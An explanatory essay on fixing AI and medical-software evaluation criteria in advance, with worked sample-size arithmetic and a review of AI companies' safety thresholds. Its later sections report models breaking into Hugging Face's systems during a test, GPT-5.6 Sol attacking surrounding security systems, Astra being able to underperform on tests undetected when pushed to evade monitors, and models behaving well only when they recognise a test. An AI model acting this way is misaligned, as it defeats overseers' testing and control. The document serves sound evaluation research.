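The protocol usefully separates the purpose from the measurement. If the hospital wants the software mainly to get urgent patients treated sooner, it cannot tell from a low miss rate whether that happens. It would also need to measure the time from X-ray to treatment.

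The comments in the third phase help catch people who register a plan after secretly finishing the test. If a reviewer asks for a different comparison group, those people cannot add one without revealing that they have already run the test. Registration can also be private, with only a regulator or review board able to read the plan. Privacy matters when publishing the questions could be dangerous, as in tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

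Pre-registration does not have to slow an evaluation down. Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to speed up its work while keeping quality high, presumably because arguments about method happen before testing begins. There is less evidence for the full protocol. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a short summary, lists six worked examples, ranging from attempts to make GPT-3 state falsehoods to a choice between two face recognition systems. Five apply the protocol to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples show that the protocol can fit very different evaluations, but not that it makes their results more reliable.

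The UK's AISI (2026) announced in July that the International Network's guidance was complete. The guidance calls pre-registration best practice and describes a demanding version of it. Evaluators should review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model. Drafting a report with blanks for the numbers quickly shows whether the planned tables would answer the question. However, this description appears in the glossary, and the step-by-step instructions do not call for a dated plan.

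Those instructions do include a strong protection against adjusting a test to fit its results. Evaluators often need to experiment with prompts to see what a model can really do. The guidance tells them to divide the test questions into three separate sets:

- a handful for first experiments, perhaps two to five
- 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final result, which nobody looks at until the adjustments are finished.

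The percentages are a rule of thumb, and they suit a chatbot better than the X-ray software, because the hospital is buying a finished product and has nothing to adjust. It can use a few images to check that the software is connected properly and keep the rest for the final test.

A plan written and dated before testing can still rest on a bad assumption. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers should publish the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, justify them and let outside experts review the justifications. For tests of an existing model, they identify three main assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that a model failing the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full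 abilities.

They would stop the development of high-risk AI if the developer could not justify these assumptions. They also concede that nobody can yet justify many of them, especially for models that might cause harm without anyone directing them to, so their rule would halt a lot of work at the leading companies. That is a serious drawback, and whether it is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The duty to declare assumptions is much easier to accept than the duty to stop, and it is useful even for ordinary products.

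The hospital's most important assumption is that radiologists will read each X-ray as carefully as they do now. If they become less careful because the software is also checking, patients could be worse off even though the software misses only 5%. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests that readers of any safety evaluation ask what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. The hospital can state in its plan that it will measure the software's misses and false alarms, and that the results will support claims about the software but not about how doctors behave when using it.

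Experts have not yet settled on common standards for any of this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices, and the results are being used in a Delphi survey to find out where specialists agree. Agreement would help an assessor defend a method to a sceptical developer, but showing that the method works would take evidence closer to that from medical trials.

### Who should set the criteria

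The decision-maker should approve the acceptance criteria because they will be accountable for any harm the criteria allow. The developer shouldn't set the criteria, because it knows roughly how well its software performs and could propose a limit that the software would just meet. It can still correct factual errors, for instance by pointing out that its product is not certified for children.

The people who would suffer from a failure also need a say. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls for an audit to include their perspectives, because the same failure can affect people differently. It suggests they may help decide which tests to run and which results to accept. In the hospital, a missed collapse harms patients, while false alarms mostly waste radiologists' time. A group of only radiologists might tolerate too many misses to avoid false alarms, and a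 group of only patients might do the reverse.

The medical director could ask an emergency doctor, a radiologist and a patient representative to propose the limits, which the executive then approves. The assessment team should check that the limits are measurable and strict enough. If it disagrees with the executive, it should record the objection in the plan before testing, because an objection raised only after the software has passed looks like an excuse to fail it.

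The limits should be based on the harm they would allow. If the hospital sees 200 collapsed lungs a year, a 5% limit would allow the software to miss ten. If the radiologists caught eight of those, two patients a year would go undiagnosed at first. The number might be higher, since cases that are hard for the software may also be hard for people.

The hospital has good reason to set the limit at 5%, even though the software is only a second reader, because a tired doctor at 4 a.m. may well take the absence of a flag as reassurance. If doctors ignored the software whenever it raised no flag, a looser limit would be reasonable, since even software that missed 30% of collapses would sometimes catch one that the radiologist had overlooked.

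It also needs a limit on false alarms. Software that flagged every X-ray would never miss a collapsed lung, and it would be useless.

### Proving when the plan was written

A plan's date needs independent proof because anyone can backdate a document. The simplest method is to upload the plan to a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date and preserves the original. The authors can keep the plan hidden until they are ready to publish it.

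A team can prove that it wrote its criteria and expected results before a test, without revealing them early, by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file. A computer calculates the hash with a standard formula, such as SHA-256, which produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to create a second file that matches the original string. After the test, the team reveals the file, and anyone can run the formula on it and check that the result matches the published string.

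This suits the hospital's list of correct diagnoses, which the vendor must not see before the test. The team should add a long random code to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, a vendor could hash likely contents until it found a match. A file containing only "maximum miss rate: 5%" would be easy to guess, since there are few plausible percentages.

A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but a dishonest team could publish the hashes of five different plans and later reveal only the one the software passed. A registry that lists every plan under the team's name makes the other four harder to hide.

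The date also doesn't prove that the plan came before the test. The hospital's image archive can help, because it can log when each X-ray first went to the software. Better still, the team could register its plan and then test the software only on patients who arrive afterwards, since nobody can have seen their results. But this could take a long time, because collapsed lungs are uncommon. The hospital can reasonably use older X-rays for the main test if the log shows that nobody had run them through the software before.

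A team can follow a registered plan and still amend it. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of the rules for comparing prediction models, required its researchers to register the rules before running anything, and they still logged 147 amendments. A later section discusses how to make such changes fairly.

### A protocol for the X-ray software

The hospital's protocol can fit on two pages. The limits below are examples, and another hospital might reasonably choose different ones.

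| Item | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Use | A second check alongside a radiologist who reads every X-ray |
| Product | The version and alarm threshold that the hospital would use, unchanged throughout the test |
| Population | Every adult who had an emergency chest X-ray in the past two years and a chest CT scan within the next three hours |
| Reference diagnosis | The CT scan, read by the visiting radiologist without seeing the software's output |
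| Expected result | A flag on each side where the CT scan shows a collapse, and no flag elsewhere |
| Maximum miss rate | 5% of collapsed lungs |
| Maximum false alarm rate | 10% of X-rays from patients without a collapsed lung |
| Subgroups | Patients lying down, patients with chronic lung disease, and X-rays taken at night, with at most 10% of collapses missed in each |
| Exclusions | Patients who had a chest drain before the X-ray or received one before the CT scan |

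The three-hour limit is there because a collapse can grow or shrink between the two scans. A drain can re-expand the lung, so a CT scan taken afterwards may show no collapse even though the X-ray was abnormal. Blurred images stay in the test because the software will have to process them in real use. If the software gives no answer for an X-ray, the team counts that as no flag. A flag on the wrong side does not count as finding the collapse.

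Some collapses that appear on CT are too small to see on an X-ray. Under this protocol they still count, which makes the 5% limit hard to meet. The hospital could instead count only collapses large enough to need treatment, but it would have to define "large enough" before seeing which ones the software missed.

Doctors order CT scans for badly injured patients and puzzling cases, so patients who have them differ from the many who have only an X-ray. The hospital should declare this weakness in the test population as an assumption. The team can add a random sample of patients without CT scans, ask a panel of three radiologists to diagnose them from the X-rays and later medical records, and report those results separately.

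The number of subgroups is deliberately small because each additional limit makes good software more likely to fail by chance, and a subgroup with only a dozen cases of collapsed lung can't support a firm conclusion. The next section explains how many cases each limit needs.

Under the decision rule, the team recommends rejection if the software exceeds either overall limit. If the software meets both but fails in a subgroup of patients, the team recommends accepting it on condition that the hospital does not use it for those patients. The team recommends full acceptance only if the software meets every limit. If there are too few cases to tell, the team reports that the test was inconclusive, and the hospital does not treat this as a pass.

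The visiting radiologist then completes the list of diagnoses. The team uploads the protocol to a public registry along with the hash of that list, and the medical director names someone outside the team to compare the final report with the protocol. The team runs the first X-ray only after these steps are complete.

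## Working out how much testing a criterion demands

The hospital has decided that the software may miss at most 5% of collapsed lungs, but it still has to decide how many to test the software on. Ten may be too few, because software that misses one in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment, two judgements that people often confuse. The 5% limit concerns safety. For confidence, testers commonly ask for 95%, which means accepting a one-in-twenty risk of being wrong.

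### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose the software misses 5% of collapsed lungs, so it has a 95% chance of catching any one. Its chance of catching two in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and its chance of catching n in a row is 0.95ⁿ. That chance is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. If the software catches all 59, either its true miss rate is below 5% or a result with less than a 5% chance has occurred.

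The same reasoning works for any limit. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p, a team must run n tests without a failure, where

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For small p, n is roughly 3/p. In 3/p tests, a system exactly at the limit would fail three times on average, and would have only about a 5% chance of not failing at all.

Software that passes a test at 95% confidence can have much less than a 95% chance of being good enough. Imagine 100 products, of which 90 miss 5% of collapsed lungs and ten miss only 2%. About four of the 90 would pass the 59-case test by luck, along with about three of the ten better products, so more than half of the products that passed would be the worse kind.

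### Choosing a size with both errors in view

Only three of the ten better products pass because 59 cases give even good software many chances to make one mistake. Software that truly misses 2% of cases has a 30% chance (0.98⁵⁹) of missing none of them. The other 70% of the time, the hospital would reject a product it would have been glad to have. This error is a false fail, and the opposite error, accepting software that does not meet the criterion, is a false pass.

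A team can reduce false fails by testing more cases and allowing a few misses. With 93 cases, software that misses 5% of cases has a 0.85% chance of missing none and a 4.15% chance of missing exactly one. These chances add up to 5%, so the team can allow one miss without raising the risk of a false pass. The other rows below come from the same calculation.

| Collapsed lungs tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if it truly misses 5% | Chance of passing if it truly misses 2% |
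|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 55% |
| 234 | 6 | 5.0% | 81% |
| 311 | 9 | 5.0% | 90% |

To choose a row, the decision-maker needs to say how good a product must be before rejecting it would be a real loss, and how often such a product should pass. If a product that misses 2% should pass at least 80% of the time, the test needs 234 cases. Software that truly misses 4% also meets the criterion, but it would pass the 311-case test only about 20% of the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take roughly 2,700 cases. When a product is only slightly better than the limit, reconsidering the limit before testing is often more sensible than running a test that large.

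The hospital sees about 200 collapsed lungs a year, so two years of records contain 400. Suppose 240 of those patients had a CT scan soon enough and no chest drain. The team can then define three outcomes in its protocol before registering it:

- **Six misses or fewer.** The software meets the limit.
- **Seven to 18 misses.** The result is inconclusive.
- **Nineteen misses or more.** The software exceeds the limit, since software that missed only 5% would do this badly less than 5% of the time.

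Software with a true miss rate of 2% would pass about 79% of the time. Ten misses out of 240, or 4.2%, is not a pass, because software with a true miss rate slightly above 5% could easily do that well by luck. For the same reason, the software in the last section would still have failed after the analyst brought its miss rate down to 4.1% by leaving out awkward images. It missed seven of the remaining 170 cases, and the most it could miss and still pass was three.

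False alarms are easier to test because healthy patients are plentiful. With 300 healthy X-rays, the team can allow up to 21 false alarms under the 10% limit, and software with a true false alarm rate of 5% will pass about 95% of the time.

The criterion is harder to test in subgroups. Showing that the software meets a 10% limit on misses requires 29 cases if it misses none, 46 if it misses one, or 61 if it misses two. If only 25 of the patients with collapsed lungs also have chronic lung disease, even perfect software cannot pass for that group. The team should count the cases beforehand and, if there are too few, either collect more or accept that it will have no verdict for those patients.

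### Looking at the results more than once

After an inconclusive result, a team will naturally want to add more patients and check again. Suppose the software's true miss rate is 5% and the team plans a 59-case test. Each time the software fails, the team extends the test to the next size in the series and applies the limit for that size.

| Look | Total cases so far | Misses allowed | Chance that it has passed by now |
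|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Second | 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Third | 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| Fourth | 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| Fifth | 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

Every row uses a correct limit for a single test of that size, but the risk of a false pass has more than doubled. Each look gives the software another chance to pass by luck, and the team stops only when it passes. The increase is larger in the example statisticians usually quote, in which researchers compare two equally good products after each of five equal batches and stop at the first difference that crosses the standard 5% threshold. They will report a difference that does not exist about 14% of the time.

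Teams can still look at results early if they plan the looks and set a stricter threshold for each. For five equal batches, a threshold of about 1.6% at each look keeps the overall error at 5%. Another common scheme makes success almost impossible at the first look and leaves a threshold of about 4% for the last, so a team that never stops early loses very little. With only two looks, the simplest method is to allow 2.5% for each. A clean run at the first look then needs 72 cases instead of 59.

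These rules apply when a team stops testing because the software has passed. A team may stop at any time if the software is doing badly, since this cannot produce a false pass. An assessor should never have to continue a live trial that is harming patients just to complete a sample.

### Choosing among several analyses

A vendor could run five separate trials of software that truly misses 5%, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, and show the hospital only the best. At least one of the five will pass about 23% of the time, by the same calculation as for a drug trial with ten outcomes. An analyst can do the same with one set of X-rays by trying five ways of grouping the patients or handling unclear images and reporting only the best result. Those analyses overlap, so the risk of a false pass is lower than 23%, but it is still above 5% by an amount that is hard to calculate.

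The usual correction divides the permitted error by the number of analyses. With five analyses, each must meet a 1% threshold, which takes 90 cases without a failure instead of 59. This keeps the overall error at or below 5% even when the analyses overlap, although it is then stricter than necessary. Naming one main analysis in advance, as registered medical trials do, avoids the extra testing.

The assessor needs to know how many analyses the team ran. If the team tried twenty and remembers five, a correction for five is too weak, and the assessor can't detect the other fifteen from the final figures. The same is true of unplanned looks at the data. This is the mathematical reason for fixing the plan first. A result of 59 correct answers that would be good evidence from the only planned test is much weaker evidence if it was the best of several.

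The correction is unnecessary when software must pass every test, as the hospital's software must for full acceptance. Extra requirements can't make a false pass more likely, but they do make false fails more likely. If good software has a 90% chance of meeting each of five limits and the results are unrelated, it has only a 59% chance of meeting them all. A team that adds limits should also add cases.

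### Failures too rare to find by testing

A 5% limit is generous by the standards of safety engineering. Stricter limits need far more tests, even if the system never fails one.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The fourth row corresponds to SIL 4, the strictest level in IEC 61508. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at that level, but also recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

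Self-driving cars are the best-known example. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far they would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same formula as above, counting each mile as a test, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it was no higher than the human rate, would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

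Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that their successor, Waymo, had reached 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, including 50 million in the previous three months. That is close to the total that once looked out of reach. But the cars covered those miles while carrying passengers on public roads, so the distance does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion that nobody could collect this evidence before release.

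Even 271 million miles is barely enough to assess deaths. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have had about three over that distance, so a handful of crashes would separate a safe fleet from an average one. The miles also span many versions of the software. After 170.7 million miles, Waymo said it did not yet have enough data to analyse fatal crashes separately. It publishes its benchmarks and methods beforehand and makes a comparison only once an earlier calculation suggests there are enough miles to detect a difference, which is a sensible protection against checking the data repeatedly until a difference appears by chance.

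The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger because there are more of them. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about three crashes causing serious injury or death over the 170.7 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 38. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covered roughly 50 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Outsiders need to know the distance travelled to make such a comparison, but companies have to report only crashes, not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

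Aircraft software has to be safer still. Regulators commonly ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from just one of the many critical systems on board.

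They then ask what a tester can conclude from a period without failures. If the tester has no other reason to trust the software, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. To have a 50% chance of running a billion hours without failure, it would first have to run that long without failure, which is about 114,000 years. The formula depends on how it represents a lack of prior knowledge, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble over this. But other statistical methods generally give answers within a factor of ten, a difference far too small to make the required testing feasible.

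A tester who already has good reason to trust the software can reach a stronger conclusion, but Littlewood and Strigini's calculations show that the conclusion then comes almost entirely from that trust. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that software will probably run for a million hours without failing, the tester essentially has to believe it beforehand. That belief must come from other evidence, such as how the developer built the software, and Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development record justifies only modest claims.

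Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either. In one command and control system where engineers fixed faults as they appeared, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The common faults appear first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so a tester who wants to be sure of the repaired software needs another long run without failures.

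Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the strictest claim testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Some engineers cite their work as proof that the limit is always about one failure in 10,000 uses, but they say they never set such a figure. Faster computers have made stricter claims possible by allowing huge numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the test results is correct.

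This applies especially to chatbots, since a developer may be able to run 2,995 prompts in an afternoon. If the AI model that marks the answers misses a third of the dangerous ones, a run with no recorded failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 670, not 1 in 1,000. And if the prompts are 30 questions reworded 100 times each, the developer may have learned little more than it would from 30 tests.

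An assessor should therefore not accept a claim about the rarest and worst failures if it relies on testing alone. This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby would put simpler safeguards around an AI model. In the hospital, the radiologist who reads every X-ray has a similar role.

### When the tests do not resemble use

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will handle in use. If they are not, running more tests makes the team more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

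Suppose the software misses 2% of collapsed lungs in patients standing up and 12% in patients lying down. Patients lying down make up 10% of the vendor's test cases but 40% of the hospital's.

| | Standing | Lying down | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test | 90% | 10% | 3% |
| Hospital's patients | 60% | 40% | 6% |

With 10,000 cases, the vendor could show beyond reasonable doubt that the software misses about 3% and meets the 5% limit, but the software would still fail at the hospital. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about conventional software. An operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

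Waymo's record has a similar gap. Its analysis covers cities with no appreciable snow and leaves out motorways because the cars have driven too few miles on them. The results are therefore good evidence about city streets in mild weather, but weak evidence about driving on a motorway in a blizzard.

A team that knows how its test cases differ from real use can correct for it. The vendor could weight each group's miss rate by that group's share of the hospital's patients, which gives an overall miss rate of 6%. Waymo similarly adjusts the human crash rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This works only for differences that somebody has thought to record. It also fails when people look for weaknesses on purpose. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary question in 10,000 may give one to nearly every person who knows which question to ask.

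The hospital avoids much of this problem by using its own patients, although those who have CT scans still differ from the rest. Before the test, the team should compare the two groups by age, position and time of day, and decide how to weight the results if the groups differ. It should also count each patient only once, because the system is likely to get five X-rays of the same collapsed lung all right or all wrong. If 48 patients have five X-rays each, they count as 48 cases, not 240.

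## Changing the plan and looking beyond it

A hospital that fixes its criteria in advance and tests enough patients can still miss a danger, because it wrote the plan before it knew what it would find. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its safety tests in advance, partly for this reason. Predefined tests may miss emerging risks, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the most accurate tests change too often for a board to approve each one beforehand. This objection and several others are serious, but each has at least a partial answer.

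### Objections to fixed criteria

A developer that knows the test can prepare its system for that test and little else. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI gave later models the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test involved in the break-in and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI had concentrated on this kind of restraint when it trained Astra, so the model may be restrained in general or only in situations like these tests. An outsider with a different test could show which more convincingly than OpenAI can.

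The usual answer is to publish the criterion but keep the test items secret. The vendor can know that its software must catch 95% of collapsed lungs, because the hospital wants it to aim for that target, but the vendor shouldn't see the test X-rays.

Secrecy also keeps test cases out of a system's training data. Suppose 180 of the hospital's 240 X-rays of collapsed lungs were in the vendor's training data, and the software had in effect memorised them. It would miss none of those and perhaps 10% of the other 60. With six misses out of 240 it would pass, even though it misses one in ten of the collapsed lungs it has never seen.

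OpenAI had a similar worry when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. The company built a new version from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. New test items become dated too, so someone has to keep paying for replacements.

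Tests also become less informative as systems improve. A score of 100% doesn't show how much more the model could do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had reached this point. Anthropic still thought its models were below the danger level, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

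Criteria last longer if they describe a harm instead of a score. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's top threshold for hacking, which partly concerns whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. That question was still useful after scores on the benchmark had reached 100%.

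The drawback is that harms leave more room for judgement, such as how many systems count as "many". Without fixed tests, a company also has to build its case from whatever evidence it has. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the sample size, questions and framing of a survey about the model's use meant it provided little evidence. A reasonable compromise is to keep the harm fixed for years and register new tests of it before each assessment.

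A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in an adversarial exercise, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. The result shows that Astra can do this, not that it usually does. Still, it means that a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence than a high one.

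Keeping test items secret doesn't solve this problem, because a model may recognise a test it has never seen. Assessors can make tests more like ordinary work, as OpenAI did with a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. They can also compare test results with behaviour in real use. The hospital can ignore this objection because its X-ray software receives no information about why an image was sent.

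### Exploratory testing

No plan covers a danger that nobody foresaw. Before agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and left out some training runs and tests in which models could use tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

An assessment therefore needs both the confirmatory test that the team registered and exploratory testing, which means searching for problems without a fixed plan. OpenAI did both with Astra, running benchmarks and having experts examine what the model could do against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a single file.

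In the hospital, the visiting radiologist might spend two days trying to fool the software, first with skin folds, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and then with images of patients with pacemakers. Suppose the software misses four of ten collapses in the patients with pacemakers. The radiologist picked difficult images, so the miss rate among all such patients may not be 40%. The team should write a criterion for patients with pacemakers, register it, and then test the software against it on other such patients whose images the radiologist has not used. Meanwhile, the hospital can tell doctors not to rely on the software for anyone with a pacemaker.

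Exploratory findings should be able to count against a system but not overturn a failed result. A danger is just as real when found by accident, but a team that searches through enough groups of patients will eventually find one in which failing software did well.

The plan should reserve time for exploration, perhaps a fifth of the team's hours, because otherwise exploration will be the first work cut when a deadline approaches. The team should also log what it tried, including ideas that led to no findings.

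### How to amend a plan

Exploration or bad luck sometimes shows that the plan is wrong. Anyone should be able to propose a change, including the developer, who may know about a fault in the test. The person who approved the original criteria should decide whether to accept it, unless they have seen the results, in which case a deputy who hasn't seen them should decide. The assessor can object in writing.

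The record of each amendment should include:

- the old wording and the new
- the date, the reason, and who proposed and approved the change
- which results each of those people had seen
- whether the change makes the test easier or harder to pass.

The third item matters most. A team that chooses between two sensible rules before seeing any results keeps its 5% risk of a false pass. If it waits and picks the rule that the software passes, the risk can be as high as 10%, because it is in effect reporting the better of two analyses. The date of a change is only a rough guide to whether results influenced it, since an amendment made on the last day of testing is harmless if nobody involved knows how the software is doing.

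People who change a rule after seeing results can ask whether they would have made the same change if the results had been the opposite. The question is useful, but most people will answer yes, so the report should also give the result under both the old rule and the new one. METR (2026) took this approach with its own review after learning that Anthropic would revise the February report. It published the original review and an updated one, listed the differences, and recommended that readers use the original.

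### A new scanner halfway through

The hospital's team is running X-rays through the software in date order. After 120 of the 240 patients with collapsed lungs, the images start to look different. The protocol doesn't mention scanners, but the emergency department bought a new type last year, and 80 of the remaining patients had their X-rays on it.

These patients stay in the test by default, because the plan covers every adult who had an emergency chest X-ray. The vendor did not design the software for this scanner, so it asks the hospital to leave these patients out. The visiting radiologist, who has seen none of the software's output, proposes keeping them in the main result and adding the scanner as a fourth subgroup, with the same 10% limit on misses as the others.

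The team pauses the test, locks the results so far and sends both proposals to the executive, who has not seen any results either. The executive chooses the radiologist's proposal because doctors will use the new scanner every day. The team registers the amendment, finishes the test and reports the outcome under all three rules:

| Rule | Collapsed lungs | Missed | Most misses allowed | Outcome |
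|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan: all scanners, 5% limit | 240 | 12 | 6 | Inconclusive |
| Added by the amendment: new scanner, 10% limit | 80 | 9 | 3 | Inconclusive |
| Vendor's proposal: older scanners only, 5% limit | 160 | 3 | 3 | Pass |

The software has not passed, and the hospital should not start using it. The last row does suggest that it may work well with the older scanners. If the hospital is willing to use it only with those scanners, the team can register that narrower claim and test it on new patients.

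The vendor's proposal was not dishonest. If the executive had approved it at the same point, the pass would have been sound for the older scanners only, and the hospital would have had to not use the software with the new one. The mistake would be to leave the new scanner's patients out of the assessment and then use the software on them anyway.

### Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

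Leading AI companies write their own criteria for catastrophic risks. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' published policies.

When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its protections before going further, which can be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking, so it paused whatever work on the model did not meet stricter security rules. Companies therefore have a reason to find that their models are still some way from a threshold, and they also write the definitions of the thresholds.

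#### OpenAI, April 2025

OpenAI's second version of its framework loosened the conditions for release. The company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The company also moved the risk of mass political manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service.

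OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company made the update to focus more sharply on the most important risks and to strengthen the requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, calls the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But the critic concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

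The revision came about two months before OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, so the old release limit was about to matter. A rule that allows dangerous abilities behind strong safeguards is defensible, and any company that makes useful models would eventually need one. The clause about rivals is harder to defend as a safety criterion, because a competitor's release does not make a model less dangerous and at most reduces how much releasing that model adds to the total danger.

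OpenAI did apply the Critical threshold to Astra. It declared on 1 September 2026 that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it two days later with stronger safeguards. It had already announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still judged Astra by the old threshold and was adding security requirements, though the timing looks bad because the announcement came eleven days after the worrying result. It is less clear who will apply the new rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the responsible team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

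#### Anthropic, February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they all have strong protections and it does not.

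Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, so by its own account no test result or immediate emergency forced the change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make commitments it will not follow. That is fair, but Anthropic openly lowered its standard based on an argument about competition, not on evidence that the models were safer than people had thought.

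The new policy also required regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first, but by August had decided, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that this scepticism was wrong because the company was disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

#### Anthropic, July 2026

A smaller revision, on 8 July, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change clarifies a rule or just makes it more convenient for the company. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company can cross it if progress doubles, so that two years' progress happens in one, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If models normally become nine times better in a year, measured by the combined effect of more computing power and better methods, doubled progress would make them 81 times better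 (9 × 9) in a year.

Under the July version, AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It had already adjusted the definition in April, and in the July change log it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

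The reasoning fits the threshold's stated purpose, but the timing is uncomfortable because the change narrowed the definition when Anthropic was close to meeting it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week later, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

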